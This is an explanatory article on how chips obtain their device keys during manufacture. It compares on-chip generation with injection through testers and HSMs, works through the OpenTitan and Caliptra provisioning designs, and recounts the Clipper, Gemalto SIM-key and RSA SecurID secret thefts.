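# On-chip key generation and externally injected device keys in chip manufacturing

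## Device keys and the stages of chip manufacture

A device key is a private cryptographic key, unique to one chip, that the chip uses to prove its identity to other machines. Chips in phones, cars, network equipment and servers carry such keys. Owners and online services rely on them to tell genuine chips from imitations and to check what software a chip is running.

A chip normally gets its device key during manufacture. With on-chip generation, the chip makes the key from its own source of random numbers and exports only the matching public key. With injection, equipment outside the chip makes the key and writes it in. The finished chips can behave identically, but with injection, some company's equipment has held the key, and anyone with a copy can use an ordinary computer to impersonate the chip. A modern chip usually passes through several firms' factories, and which companies could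 have copied the key depends on how the chip was made.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of a secret number and a public value that follows from it. Many device keys use an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. A published standard fixes the curve and a starting point G. The private key is a whole number d, which a random number generator picks between 1 and n − 1, where n is the number of different points that repeated addition of G can reach. The public key is the point

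Q = dG,

the sum of d copies of G. A computer gets from d to Q in a few hundred additions, by repeated doubling. Going from Q back to d takes about √n steps with the best published general method for ordinary computers. On the common 256-bit curve P-256 that means about 2^128 steps, far more than anyone can carry out. The estimate holds only if the generator could have picked any d in the range. If a faulty generator picks from a million values, an outsider can compute all million public keys and look for Q among them.

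To sign a message, the holder of d reduces the message to a number e with a public hash function and picks a fresh secret random number k. The signer then computes r, the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and s = (e + rd)/k, with all arithmetic modulo n. The signature is the pair (r, s). A verifier who has only Q computes (e/s)G + (r/s)Q. Because Q = dG, this sum equals ((e + rd)/s)G, which is kG, so its horizontal coordinate must match r.

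Other signature schemes serve the same purpose. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* provides for two certificates per chip that contains Caliptra, an open-source security block that companies build into larger chips. One certificate carries a 96-byte elliptic-curve signature, and the other carries a 4,627-byte signature under ML-DSA-87, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. With either scheme, somebody may have had a copy of the private key.

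A valid signature shows that the signer holds the private key belonging to Q, but the verifier also needs a certificate to confirm that Q belongs to a genuine chip. The certificate is a short document, signed by an issuer, that ties Q to a serial number and a manufacturer. The issuer is a certification authority, often run by the chip vendor or the device maker. The chip, or the factory on its behalf, sends the issuer a certificate signing request containing Q and gets the certificate back. The IEEE standard for these factory certificates, 802.1AR, uses the name IDevID, for initial device identity. Richardson (2026), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, describes a common three-level arrangement in which an offline root key signs the keys of subordinate authorities, which stay online and sign the certificates of individual chips. A buyer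 who has the root's public key can check the whole chain.

Device keys are used mainly for attestation, in which the chip signs a report stating its identity and the software it runs, and a remote party uses the report to decide whether to deal with it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference text on the subject, calls the reporting device the attester, the report evidence, and the party that appraises it the verifier. In its examples, a bank's server refuses to transact with a system that is not known to be in a good state, and a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model only to devices that pass the check. To prevent the replay of an old report, the verifier can send a random number for the chip to include. None of these checks helps against someone who has d, because that person can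 sign a report with any contents, from any computer, and the signature will be correct. Birkholz and colleagues therefore consider protecting the factory process that installs the key as important as protecting the device itself, since a compromise of either lets attackers forge evidence.

A chip can take its device key from a true random number generator (TRNG), a circuit that draws random bits from physical noise. Because a TRNG's output differs every time, the chip must store the result, as Bellemare (2024) notes in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, a paper on the protected areas of processors. A common store is a bank of fuses, one-time programmable memory in which each bit can change only once. Caliptra divides its fuses into partitions, and writing a checksum into a partition locks it against further changes. The fuses may hold the device key itself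 or a seed, a secret random value from which the chip derives keys by a fixed calculation.

The corresponding equipment outside the chip is the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that generates, stores and uses keys under an access policy. Issuers keep their signing keys in HSMs, and factories that inject device keys can use HSMs to generate them.

### From design house to buyer

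A chip vendor that owns no factory designs the circuit and sends the layout to a foundry. Chips made from the same layout are alike, so the vendor can only build in values that all of them share, and nothing in the layout can identify a single chip. Caliptra, for instance, has an unlock password that is a constant of the circuit. The foundry could in principle work out such a constant from the layout, so a constant is a poor place to store a secret.

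The foundry then produces wafers, discs that each carry many copies of the chip, called dies. The fuses are still blank. A Caliptra die starts in a "raw" state with every fuse bit at zero, and it does almost nothing until someone supplies the unlock password.

At wafer test, a tester touches the contacts of each die with fine needles and powers it up. The tester may belong to the foundry or to a separate test house. It calibrates the analog circuits, finds the dies that do not work, and writes the first data that distinguish one die from another. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the factory specification of an open-source security chip, has the tester write a device identifier and unlock tokens into one-time programmable memory at this stage. The tokens are passwords that will reopen or close the chip's test functions later, and they reach each die unencrypted. The tester can then lock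 the dies before they are shipped to the next factory.

That factory usually belongs to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) contractor, called a test house here, which packages and tests chips for other companies. The test house cuts the wafer into dies and encloses each die in a package with external contacts. A tester on the same premises then unlocks the packaged chip and runs the final test.

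Final test is a natural point for a chip to acquire its device key. CHIPS Alliance describes the Caliptra sequence as if it all took place there. After testing, the tester moves the chip into a manufacturing state, in which the chip's secret seed is written into fuses. The tester gets a certificate signing request from the chip and forwards it to an HSM, which checks it and signs the certificate. Finally, the tester moves the chip into a production state. Fuses record these states, so the chip cannot return to an earlier one.

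The secrets come late because the test ports could expose them. While a Caliptra chip is in its unlocked test states, the tester can directly access the processor cores and internal test circuitry, and might be able to read any secret in the chip. In production, the same port reaches only the block that manages the chip's state, unless someone presents an authorized signature to unlock debugging. OpenTitan follows a similar order. According to OpenTitan's *Manufacturing Firmware*, two of the chip's three secret fuse partitions stay empty until the last manufacturing stage, called personalization. The third, which the factory fills earlier, is used to move the chip between its test states.

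The test house therefore owns the machine in contact with the chip when the chip gets its key. OpenTitan trusts neither the foundry nor the test house to keep device secrets or certificate-signing keys. The only components on the factory floor that the specification trusts with secrets are the chip and the provisioning appliance, which is a server with an attached HSM. The scheme still assumes that the foundry and the test house will not collude to attack the method the chip uses to authenticate itself to this appliance.

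From the test house, the chip goes to a board maker. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists original equipment manufacturers, original device manufacturers and system integrators among the company's direct customers, so an NVIDIA processor may pass through another firm's factory before it reaches the organization that will run it. The board maker solders the chip to a circuit board and presses the board onto a "bed of nails", an array of contacts through which a test system loads the first software. Richardson notes that boards may travel to another country between assembly and this test. If the device maker, not the chip vendor, is responsible for the identity, the key may not be generated or written until this stage, while the board is connected to the board maker's equipment.

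Richardson suggests asking how many people take part in this initialization. The number is zero for a fully automated line and probably some multiple of three for a factory with three eight-hour shifts. A lower number is not clearly better, because although people can take bribes, an attack on a line without people may be hard to notice.

The buyer comes last, though some buyers take part in earlier stages. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a set of slides by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers at Google and Microsoft, describes three cases. A company that builds chips for its own use provisions the seed, collects the certificate requests and issues the certificates itself. A vendor that builds for one customer provisions the seed and collects the requests, then passes them securely to the customer, which signs the certificates when the chips arrive. A vendor that sells on the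 open market does all three steps itself. In the second case, the customer issues the certificates even though the seed was provisioned on the vendor's tester, so a buyer cannot tell from control of the certificate who handled the secret behind it.

### The two designs and their names

In on-chip generation, the chip runs its TRNG, stores the result permanently and computes the public key. Only the public key leaves the chip, usually inside a certificate request. When the certificate comes back, the chip stores it and sets a flag or blows a fuse so that it will never generate another identity. Richardson calls such a key *device-generated*. No outside equipment needs to hold the private key d, but the key's security depends on a random number generator that the manufacturer may have no good way to verify. On-chip generation can also slow the production line, because the chip must generate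 the key before it can request a certificate, and the line may then have to wait for the issuer to answer.

In injection, equipment outside the chip generates the key pair, obtains the certificate and writes both into the chip. Richardson calls such keys *infrastructure-generated*. The manufacturer can use a generator it has good reason to trust, and it can prepare keys and certificates in advance so that they don't hold up the production line. A single write can load the firmware, key and certificate together. But the equipment has the private key, so a dishonest employee or an intruder might obtain it. Encryption protects the key only in transit. As Birkholz and colleagues observe, the key must be available unencrypted wherever the factory creates or applies it, and the key used to encrypt it must already have been delivered securely.

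A design between these, which Richardson calls *device/infrastructure-co-generated*, has the chip and the manufacturer each compute the same key from a shared seed. The taxonomy also names five methods after vegetables, two of which use a secure element, a separate tamper-resistant chip for keys. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes five very similar methods in its guidance on connecting devices to networks, but numbers them.

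| Richardson's name | Origin of the key | NIST's method |
|---|---|---|
| Avocado | The device's own random number generator | 1 |
| Broccoli | Factory equipment outside the device | 3 |
| Carrot | A seed in the chip, with a copy at the device maker | 5 |
| Squash | A secure element inside the device | 2 |
| Spinach | The factory of the secure element's supplier | 4 |

Further terms describe how keys and certificates are delivered. A test port writes *mechanically-installed* keys and certificates directly into storage. *Mechanically-transferred* ones pass through the processor over a physically private connection, and *network-transferred* ones arrive over a network interface.

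The vocabulary is useful but unsettled. Richardson's text is an Internet-Draft of the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), dated 24 August 2026, and under the terms in its front matter it may be cited only as "work in progress". NIST's guide links to an older version, which used the name "bamboo" for the method now called "broccoli". The draft is meant to name the methods, not to rank them, and a name does not always specify where the key was. Under "spinach", Richardson has the supplier generate the key pair in its factory, but leaves open whether this happens in the secure element or in a machine beside it. NIST places the generation inside the element. The location matters because it affects who might have a copy of the key.

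### Seeing a key, guessing it, and forging an identity

A party *sees* a key if it has the private key unencrypted in equipment it controls, keeps a copy, or can recompute the key from a secret it holds. The last condition covers a device maker that has destroyed every private key but can recompute them from seeds it still has.

A party *guesses* a key if it finds a private key it never saw by exploiting a generator that drew from too few possibilities. This requires only public keys, which are freely available from devices, and no access to the factory.

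A party *forges an identity* if it obtains a valid certificate for a key of its own, without knowing any chip's private key. The most damaging way is to steal the issuer's signing key. Richardson writes that a thief with this key can create new identities, and can impersonate any specific device by attaching its identity to a key pair of the thief's choosing. Another way is to get an honest issuer to sign a false certificate, for example by replacing the chip's public key with one's own before it reaches the issuer. The issuer can recover from this more easily by revoking the certificate, if it finds out and the system supports revocation.

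On-chip generation does not prevent someone from swapping the public key before the issuer certifies it, even if the private key never leaves the chip. Birkholz and colleagues therefore say only that the problem "may lessen" with on-chip generation, because the integrity of the public key's chain of custody must be protected even though the key need not be secret. For this reason, both Caliptra and OpenTitan have the chip attach a keyed checksum to the data it exports, and the equipment on the issuer's side verifies it before signing.

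Extraction from a finished chip, for instance by imaging the fuses, threatens both designs alike.

By the definition of seeing used here, a vendor can see device keys even if none of its employees can read them. Suppose a chip vendor generates the keys in an HSM whose policy allows them to be exported only in encrypted form for the intended chip. The vendor still sees the keys because they exist unencrypted in a machine it controls, and an outsider has only the vendor's word about how that machine is configured. The exposure is much smaller than with a file of keys on a disk, and an estimate of how likely a leak is should reflect that, but a list of the parties that could leak the keys should still include the vendor. A party controls a machine if it can administer it, even if the machine is in someone else's building. If OpenTitan's provisioning appliance is at the test house but only the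 vendor can administer it, the vendor sees the injected keys and the test house does not.

A wrapped key is encrypted so that only the intended chip can decrypt it, so a tester can relay the key without being able to read it. This protection fails if the tester can substitute its own public key for the chip's, because it could then decrypt the device key it receives. OpenTitan blocks the substitution with the same kind of keyed checksum, which depends on a secret that the chip and the appliance share and the tester lacks.

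A factory computer that generates a key, writes it into the chip and then deletes its copy has still held the key. According to NIST, the key is exposed before it reaches secure storage, and remains exposed afterwards if nobody deletes the original. Deletion ends the later exposure but does not remove a copy that someone took in the meantime. The factory can shorten the interval by generating each key at the moment of writing and never storing it. Richardson considers the reduction immense, but the factory then gives up most of the convenience of preparing keys in advance, which was a large part of the case for injection.

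## Keys generated outside the chip and written into it

A manufacturer that injects device keys has to move each secret from the machine that generated it to the chip, often in another company's factory. Birkholz and colleagues note that both the generator and the path to the chip need protection. OpenTitan's injection process keeps the secret encrypted until it reaches the chip. Simpler schemes leave it readable for part of the way, which exposes it to more companies.

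### OpenTitan's injection process

The process has seven steps, which OpenTitan numbers P0 to P6. It involves the chip, the tester and the provisioning appliance, which is the server with an attached HSM that the vendor trusts with secrets. The tester relays all messages between the chip and the appliance.

The packaged chip arrives locked. The tester reads the chip's identifier through the test port, and the appliance returns the matching unlock tokens. If all chips share the same tokens, the tester can skip reading the identifier.

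The tester sends two tokens, one to unlock the chip and one to move it from its test states into an operational state. The tester then loads the personalization software, which will install the secrets. The chip runs this program only if its signature passes a check against public keys in the chip's read-only memory. The program handles the secrets unencrypted, so without this check the test house could load one that sends them back out. Anyone who can sign personalization software could still load such a program.

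The program uses the chip's own random number generator to pick a secret number r, then computes R = rG. Together, r and R form a temporary elliptic-curve key pair. The program sends out R and the chip's identifier with an authentication tag, a keyed checksum that prevents the tester from substituting its own public key. The chip sends this message only in an operational state, and repeats it continuously so that the tester does not have to read it at an exact moment. The appliance recomputes the tag, and the tester aborts the process if the two tags differ.

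The appliance generates the chip's secrets, unencrypted, as seeds from which the chip will derive its identity key. The chip's certificate travels in the same package, so the appliance must already know the chip's public key, which it can compute only after computing the private key. OpenTitan's specification leaves open whether this computation happens inside the HSM or in the server's memory. An intruder who controlled the server could read its memory, but would still have to defeat the HSM's protections to read secrets held in the HSM.

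The appliance then encrypts the package. It has a permanent key pair, s and S = sG, and makes a fresh pair, e and E = eG, for each package. From the points eR and sR it derives an encryption key. The chip can compute the same two points, because

eR = erG = rE and sR = srG = rS.

The tester has access to R, E and S, but it cannot compute either point without one of the private numbers. The first point gives every package a new encryption key. Computing the second requires s or r, so a package that decrypts correctly must have come from the appliance. The encrypted package passes through the local network and the tester, then enters the chip through a serial port.

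The chip checks that S is on a list of approved senders in the signed personalization software. It then computes the encryption key, checks that nobody has altered the package, and decrypts it. The secrets are now unencrypted in the chip as well, first in its working memory and then in the fuses and flash memory where the program installs them. The chip erases r at the end of personalization. A thief who recorded the package and later stole s could not decrypt the package, provided the appliance had discarded e and kept no copy of the secrets.

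**P5.** The tester loads the factory image, which is the software the chip will ship with. The identity key depends on the seeds and on a hash of part of this image, so the image must be the one the appliance assumed in P3.

The chip restarts, derives its identity key pair from the stored secrets and compares the public key with the one in the certificate. The chip uses the unencrypted secrets again in this step, but the tester receives only the result of the comparison.

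If everything works as intended, the secrets are never readable outside the appliance and the chip. However, the specification is a design that doesn't necessarily describe factory practice, and it has some open items. For example, its decryption pseudocode generates a new random key where the chip would have to use r.

### Unencrypted writing and key files

In the simplest form of injection, the generator gives the tester an unencrypted key and the tester writes it into the chip. Network protocols that let a server generate a device's key strongly recommend encrypting the key for transfer. Richardson explains that factories often can't do this because a blank device has no private key yet, so it may have no way to decrypt. Richardson considers an unencrypted transfer acceptable over a private wired network whose addresses can't be reached from outside, and says such a network can often be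 made as secure as a direct connection to a bed-of-nails test fixture.

The protection is then physical. According to Birkholz and colleagues, it can range from a secure enclave within the silicon to a building considered secure because it has locked doors and limited access. Locked doors keep outsiders away from the key, but the test house still has access to it because its machine holds the key. A copy could also survive by accident, for instance if the tester logs the data it writes.

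The generator can also run long before the chips exist. It produces a file with a serial number, private key and certificate for each chip, which is then delivered to the factory. The tester takes the next unused record for each chip. A million P-256 private keys occupy only 32 megabytes, so a thief could steal the keys of a whole product line on a memory stick. Encrypting the file protects it in transit, but factory equipment has to decrypt each record before the tester can write it to the chip unencrypted. The factory also has to make sure that no record goes into two chips, and it has to destroy unused records because anyone who has one can use its certified identity.

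Chip vendors sometimes write key material supplied by their customers into chips. Microchip's *Secure Provisioning of TrustCUSTOM* tells buyers of certain security chips to sign a non-disclosure agreement and then send their secrets, keys and certificates to Microchip through its "secret exchange process". Microchip writes the material into the chips before delivery. If a customer generates its own device keys and sends them this way, both the customer and Microchip see them.

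| Delivery | Where the key is unencrypted, apart from the chip | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted to the chip | The appliance | The chip vendor, if it administers the appliance |
| Written unencrypted through the tester | The generator and the tester | The generator's operator and the test house |
| File delivered in advance | The generator, the factory equipment that decrypts the file, and the tester | The generator's operator, the factory's operator, the test house, and anyone else who stores the file and can decrypt it |

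One company may fill several of these roles. If a vendor generates the keys and tests its own chips, writing the keys unencrypted does not expose them to another company, but it does give the vendor's staff and any intruder more places to find them.

### The key that protects the key

If a manufacturer encrypts a device key for delivery, the chip needs another key to decrypt it, and somebody has to deliver that key safely too. Birkholz and colleagues describe this problem as recursive, since each key that protects another needs "an additional level of protection and so on".

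With public-key encryption, nobody has to deliver a decryption key to an OpenTitan chip, because the chip makes its own temporary key pair. But the authentication tag on R depends on a secret shared by the chip and the appliance, and that secret must have reached the chip earlier.

OpenTitan does not publish how the two sides obtain this secret in the injection process. *Provisioning System* (2025), a related OpenTitan document, shows how this can work when the chip generates its own keys. At wafer test, the tester requests a 256-bit "wafer authentication secret" from the appliance and passes it to the die, along with two 128-bit tokens that control the test functions. At final test, the chip uses a key derived from this secret to authenticate the data for its certificates. The die has no key of its own at wafer test, so the tester presumably handles the secret unencrypted. The security of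 the later steps therefore depends on the wafer-test equipment and the people who have access to it.

If the injection process uses a secret of the same kind, that would explain why OpenTitan assumes that the foundry and the test house do not collude. Suppose the foundry runs the wafer test and gives the test house a copy of the secret. The test house could then compute a valid tag for its own public key, and the appliance would send it a package encrypted to that key. The two firms could not re-encrypt the stolen secrets for the real chip, because that would require s or r. They would have a certified identity that no chip has, and would need the appliance to serve the same chip a second time before they could ship that chip. An appliance that refused to serve the same identifier twice would make the theft easier to notice. If one company performs both tests, it can attempt this alone.

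A secret built into the circuit layout would not have to be delivered to each chip, but every chip would share it. In OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the token that first unlocks a blank die is the same for all devices. Leaking that token would be much less serious than leaking device keys, because a blank die has no secrets to steal.

### What an HSM's policies decide

An injected device key has to leave the HSM to reach the chip, so its secrecy depends on the HSM's export policy. An issuer's signing key can stay inside one HSM, because the HSM can make the signatures itself. Under a strict export policy, the HSM releases a device key only in encrypted form, for a chip whose authentication tag it has checked. If a looser policy lets an operator choose the encryption key, the operator could choose a public key whose private key they knew and read every device key, while the log would show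 only encrypted exports.

The label "non-exportable" can mislead, partly because carmakers also use the name HSM for a security block inside a chip. Medam and Bruce (2026), in *Automotive HSMs*, write that manufacturers typically provision keys into these blocks during manufacture or early in the life cycle and designate them as non-exportable. This designation prevents the chip from releasing its copy of a key but does not affect a copy in the equipment that generated the key.

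An issuer needs a backup of its signing key in case equipment fails, because without the key it can issue no more certificates under it. Richardson lists loss of access to a private key, along with disclosure, among an issuer's main failures. A factory that loses a device key before installation can generate another, so backing up device keys mostly creates more copies to guard. If the HSM computes all device keys from one master secret, however, backing up that secret also backs up every device key.

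A manufacturer can split a backup of a key into n shares, of which any k are enough to restore the key and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. Richardson calls the people who hold the shares "key-executives". With k = 3, three dishonest holders can rebuild the key together, possibly on a machine without the HSM's restrictions.

An administrator who can change the export and backup policies, or replace the software that enforces them, can bypass those policies. OpenTitan's appliance runs only signed applications and receives its own secrets from a cloud service that authenticates it first. This limits what someone on the factory floor can do, but whoever signs the appliance's applications or administers the cloud service might be able to obtain device keys without entering the factory.

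OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* describes stricter handling for another secret, the token that reopens a chip when a customer returns it for failure analysis. The appliance generates a separate token for each chip and does not retain it, so someone who later stole the appliance would not find the tokens of chips that had already left. The chip stores only a hash of the token, and the readable value goes into an encrypted record that only an offline HSM can decrypt. A vendor could handle injected device secrets the same way if it wanted to recover them later, or keep no record if it did not.

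OpenTitan also offers a tool that manufacturers can use to generate and manage keys in an HSM for injection into chips, though its developers still call it a work in progress. Public tools make the general method easier to inspect, but the key export and administrator settings are in the factory's own HSM.

### Why manufacturers inject keys

A manufacturer that injects keys can use one random number generator for all its chips, such as a certified one in an HSM, and test its output at length. But a fault in this generator could weaken the keys of every chip at once.

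*TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which injection helped. The study examined 78 firmware versions of the trusted platform module (TPM), a security component in most modern computers. Some Infineon TPMs had a key-generation flaw that made their keys practical to break. The researchers had two factory-installed device keys from these versions, and neither showed the flaw, so Infineon had apparently generated them outside the chip. Two keys are a small sample, but the case shows that an injected key can be safe even if the chip itself generates weak keys.

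Encrypted injection still depends partly on the chip's random number generator. If an OpenTitan chip picked its temporary number r from too few possibilities, someone who had recorded the messages could try every possible r until one matched R, then decrypt the package. This attacker would need a recording from inside the factory, whereas if a chip generates its device key with the same weak generator, anyone who has the public key can attempt the search.

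A manufacturer that keeps copies of keys can also restore a key that a chip has lost, for example through damage to its flash memory, although the copies could leak. Restoring an identity key is of little use, because the issuer can certify a new one if the manufacturer can authenticate the device some other way. Restoring a key that decrypts data is more useful. Richardson mentions devices that use a factory-installed key to decrypt software updates. A device that lost this key could not decrypt updates already encrypted for it.

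Some keys have to exist in more than one place. A SIM card, for example, shares a secret with the phone network. Richardson also describes key pairs that phone makers load into large batches of phones, so that a phone can prove its model without identifying itself individually. The phones in a batch could not share a key if each chip generated its own at random. These batch keys fall outside the definition of a device key, but a manufacturer that already has equipment for injecting them may find it convenient to inject device keys too.

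### How much time injection saves

Richardson notes that preparing certificates in advance prevents an unreliable connection to the issuer from stopping the production line. The first TPM specifications required each chip to generate its own device key, called the endorsement key, but later revisions allowed injection. Svenda and colleagues attribute the change to the slow generation of RSA keys.

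An RSA key is built from two large secret prime numbers. The chip tests random numbers until it finds two primes, and the number of attempts varies by chance. According to Svenda and colleagues, a separate TPM chip takes seconds on average, but can take minutes or longer. Factories process these chips in batches, and the whole batch waits for the slowest chip. An elliptic-curve key needs no such search, because almost any random number in the permitted range works.

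Noseda and Künzli (2022), in *A Quantitative Comparison Between Renesas's Trusted Secure IP Cryptographic Hardware*, and two secure elements, measured the difference. The medians of 100 runs were:

| Key type | Infineon OPTIGA Trust M | NXP SE050 | Security engine in Renesas RX72N |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 3.99 s | 3.77 s | 3.06 s |
| Elliptic curve P-256 | 0.064 s | 0.21 s | about 0.001 s |

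An earlier run of the benchmark, in *Crypto Acceleration for IoT* (Noseda and Rüst, 2021), gave similar results for the two secure elements, with median P-256 times of 0.064 and 0.22 seconds.

Suppose a factory has to produce a million chips that generate keys as fast as the Trust M, using a tester that handles 64 chips at once, for a total of 15,625 batches. Noseda and Künzli found that the RSA times had a standard deviation of about 45 to 65% of their mean. If the times follow a gamma distribution, a common model for waits of this kind, the slowest of 64 chips typically takes 10 to 14 seconds, so RSA generation occupies the tester for about 43 to 61 hours. P-256 times hardly vary, so each batch takes about 0.064 seconds and the million chips take 17 minutes, or 55 minutes with the slower SE050.

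If tester time costs an assumed $200 an hour, RSA generation would add about one cent per chip, and P-256 generation less than a fiftieth of a cent. One cent can matter for a very cheap chip, and the cost would be higher on a tester that handled fewer chips at once. If the model is right, the minutes-long delays that Svenda and colleagues mention would be extremely rare with these secure elements.

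The speed argument therefore still partly holds for RSA, and most TPM endorsement keys are still RSA-2048. Evidence from TPMs also fits this explanation. Certification documents for STMicroelectronics chips describe key generation in an HSM, and Svenda and colleagues found signs of injected keys in separate TPM chips from Infineon and Nuvoton. They found none in the firmware TPMs of Intel and AMD, which run on much faster processors, but this is weaker evidence because they had few keys to examine and their test can miss an injected key.

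Injecting elliptic-curve keys saves almost no generation time. OpenTitan's process saves none, because the chip has to generate a temporary elliptic-curve key pair before it can receive the package.

Post-quantum signatures do not bring back the problem with RSA key generation. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) reports timings on a small 125 MHz processor. Generating a key took 39.8 milliseconds for ML-DSA-44, 68.4 for ML-DSA-65 and 114.3 for ML-DSA-87, the version that Caliptra uses. The times varied by less than 1%. The tester in the example would need about half an hour to generate ML-DSA-87 keys for a million chips at this speed.

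Signing is slower and less predictable because an ML-DSA signer discards unsuitable attempts and starts again. An ML-DSA-87 signature took 355 milliseconds on average, and the slowest 1% of runs took more than 1.1 seconds. If each chip signed its own certificate request during production, a batch of 64 would wait roughly 1.2 seconds for key generation and signing, or about five hours per million chips. When an OpenTitan chip generates its own secrets, it avoids this delay by authenticating its public key with a keyed checksum.

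SLH-DSA, a more conservative post-quantum scheme built from trees of hashes, is far more demanding. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) compares the energy that Raspberry Pi computers need for signing. On the 32-bit models, ML-DSA-44 took 19 to 24% more energy than an elliptic-curve signature, while SLH-DSA took so much more that the paper plots the results on a logarithmic scale. Injecting the key would not make SLH-DSA practical for a slow chip, because generating a key requires only one of the several layers of trees needed for a signature. A chip too slow to generate a key in the factory would take even longer to sign each report.

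Injection avoids the wait for the issuer, but there are other ways to do so. OpenTitan lets the factory's appliance sign certificates, so a chip that has generated its own key only has to wait for a machine on the same premises. However, this puts certificate-signing secrets in a building that may belong to another company, and a thief who extracted them could forge identities. Alternatively, the factory can collect the certificate requests and have the issuer sign them later, as in the Caliptra arrangement where the customer issues the certificates after delivery. A manufacturer can still save a few steps by writing the firmware, key and certificate together in one unencrypted operation, but then its test house sees every key.

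## What happened to secrets made outside the device

Organizations that made secrets for devices have deliberately kept copies and have had copies stolen. Three well-known cases involve the encryption key in a telephone chip, the secret in a SIM card and the seed in a login token, none of which is a device key. A fourth case involves private keys that sign attestations in Android phones, so it is the most relevant to device key injection.

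### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let US authorities decrypt them with legal authorization. Each chip had its own secret 80-bit unit key. The factory programmed this key in so that two government escrow agents could each keep half of the information needed to reconstruct it.

Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip: A Technical Summary*, described the planned procedure. It would take place in a vault at Mykotronx, the company that programmed the chips, in sessions of about 300 chips. A representative of each escrow agent would enter a secret 80-bit number into a laptop. From these two numbers and a chip's serial number, the laptop would calculate two 80-bit values, U₁ and U₂, and combine them into the unit key

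U = U₁ ⊕ U₂,

where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever the two values differ and a 0 wherever they agree. U₁ alone is no help in finding U, because any U is possible until U₂ is known. The representatives would leave with a floppy disk each, one holding the U₁ values and the other the U₂ values. A further disk, with the finished unit keys, was for programming the chips. Afterwards the staff would discard all data left in the vault, and might destroy the laptop too.

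During the session, the laptop held about 300 unit keys unencrypted. Afterward, neither agent alone could see any of the keys, but together they could see all of them.

At the start of each call, a Clipper chip sent a 128-bit access field along with the encrypted speech. The field contained the key for that call, encrypted with the unit key, as well as the chip's identifier and a 16-bit checksum. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a key common to all Clipper chips. Investigators would remove this outer layer, read the identifier, ask both agents for their halves of the unit key and decrypt the call.

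*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described the weakness that became public, which did not involve stolen keys. It showed that a user could try random access fields until one passed the 16-bit checksum. This took about 2^16 attempts, or some 42 minutes on a prototype. The receiving chip would then accept the call, but investigators would find no usable key in the field.

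AT&T sold only thousands of its Clipper telephone devices, mostly to the government, and NIST withdrew the standard in 2015. No theft of the escrowed keys has become public, but with so few devices in use there was little reason to attempt one. The government announced that it would keep Clipper's keys, whereas a manufacturer that injects keys can keep copies without telling anyone.

### SIM card keys at Gemalto

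A SIM card and its phone network share a 128-bit secret. The network uses it to authenticate the card, and both use it to derive the keys that encrypt calls. Card makers commonly generated these secrets, wrote them into the cards and sent each network operator a file listing them. Gemalto, the largest card maker, produced about two billion SIM cards a year.

In *The Great SIM Heist*, published in The Intercept on 19 February 2015, Scahill and Begley used documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the British and American signals intelligence agencies, GCHQ and the NSA, had been collecting such files. According to the documents, GCHQ searched the email of employees of card makers and operators, because some of the files were sent by email or file transfer with weak encryption or none. In one two-week period it went through the accounts of 130 people and obtained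 nearly 8,000 keys for phones in ten countries. In another, it obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. GCHQ also wrote that it had planted software on several Gemalto machines and believed it had the company's "entire network".

Anyone with a copy of a card's secret can record its owner's encrypted calls from the air and decrypt them without the operator's help. They can also decrypt calls recorded before the theft.

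Gemalto published its reply on 25 February. It had detected sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011, including fake emails that appeared to come from its own staff, and now thought GCHQ and the NSA had probably been behind them. But it said the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys, and so could not have stolen keys on a massive scale there. Gemalto also said the agencies could have intercepted keys on the way to operators only in rare cases, because it had widely introduced a secure transfer system by 2010. It said it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators named in the documents. One of the four was the Somali operator from which the agencies had reportedly taken 300,000 keys.

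These replies are partly persuasive. If Gemalto never supplied the Somali operator, those keys must have come from another card maker or from the operator, and the problem was wider than one company. But six days is a short time to reconstruct intrusions from about five years earlier, and Gemalto had a strong commercial interest in a reassuring answer.

Gemalto also said that stolen keys would expose only second-generation (2G) calls. Third- and fourth-generation networks still derive their encryption keys from the secret in the SIM card, but a thief can't repeat the calculation without additional values chosen by the operator. If the thief has those values too, for instance because they were in the same file, the newer networks give no protection against this attack.

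Nobody has published a full count of the stolen keys. The documents cover several hundred thousand, mostly from a few months of 2010.

### The SecurID seeds

RSA, then part of the storage company EMC, sold SecurID login tokens. A token uses the time and a secret seed to calculate the number it displays, which typically changes every 60 seconds. The customer's login server has a copy of the seed and calculates the same number. RSA generated the seeds, put them into the tokens, gave each customer a file of the seeds for its tokens, and kept copies.

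In March 2011, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, announced in an open letter that intruders had taken information related to SecurID. Uri Rivner of RSA explained on the company's blog that the attack began with emails to small groups of employees. One employee opened an attached spreadsheet titled "2011 Recruitment plan", which exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash. The intruders then moved from that computer to more valuable accounts and servers.

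Coviello did not say in his letter that seeds were among the stolen data. He wrote that the information did not allow a "successful direct attack" on customers but could weaken their protection as part of a broader attack. A thief with a seed can calculate the token's number at any moment, but usually also needs the user's name and PIN, and has to know which token belongs to which user.

Ten years later, former employees gave a fuller account in the Wired article *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* (Greenberg, 2021). They said the intruders had copied seeds from a server known inside the company as the "seed warehouse".

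In June 2011 Coviello confirmed that an attacker had used the stolen information to try to break into Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, which said it had stopped the attack. About 40 million SecurID tokens were in use. RSA offered to replace those of many business customers, and EMC recorded costs of $66 million for the second quarter. The number of seeds the thieves took has never become public.

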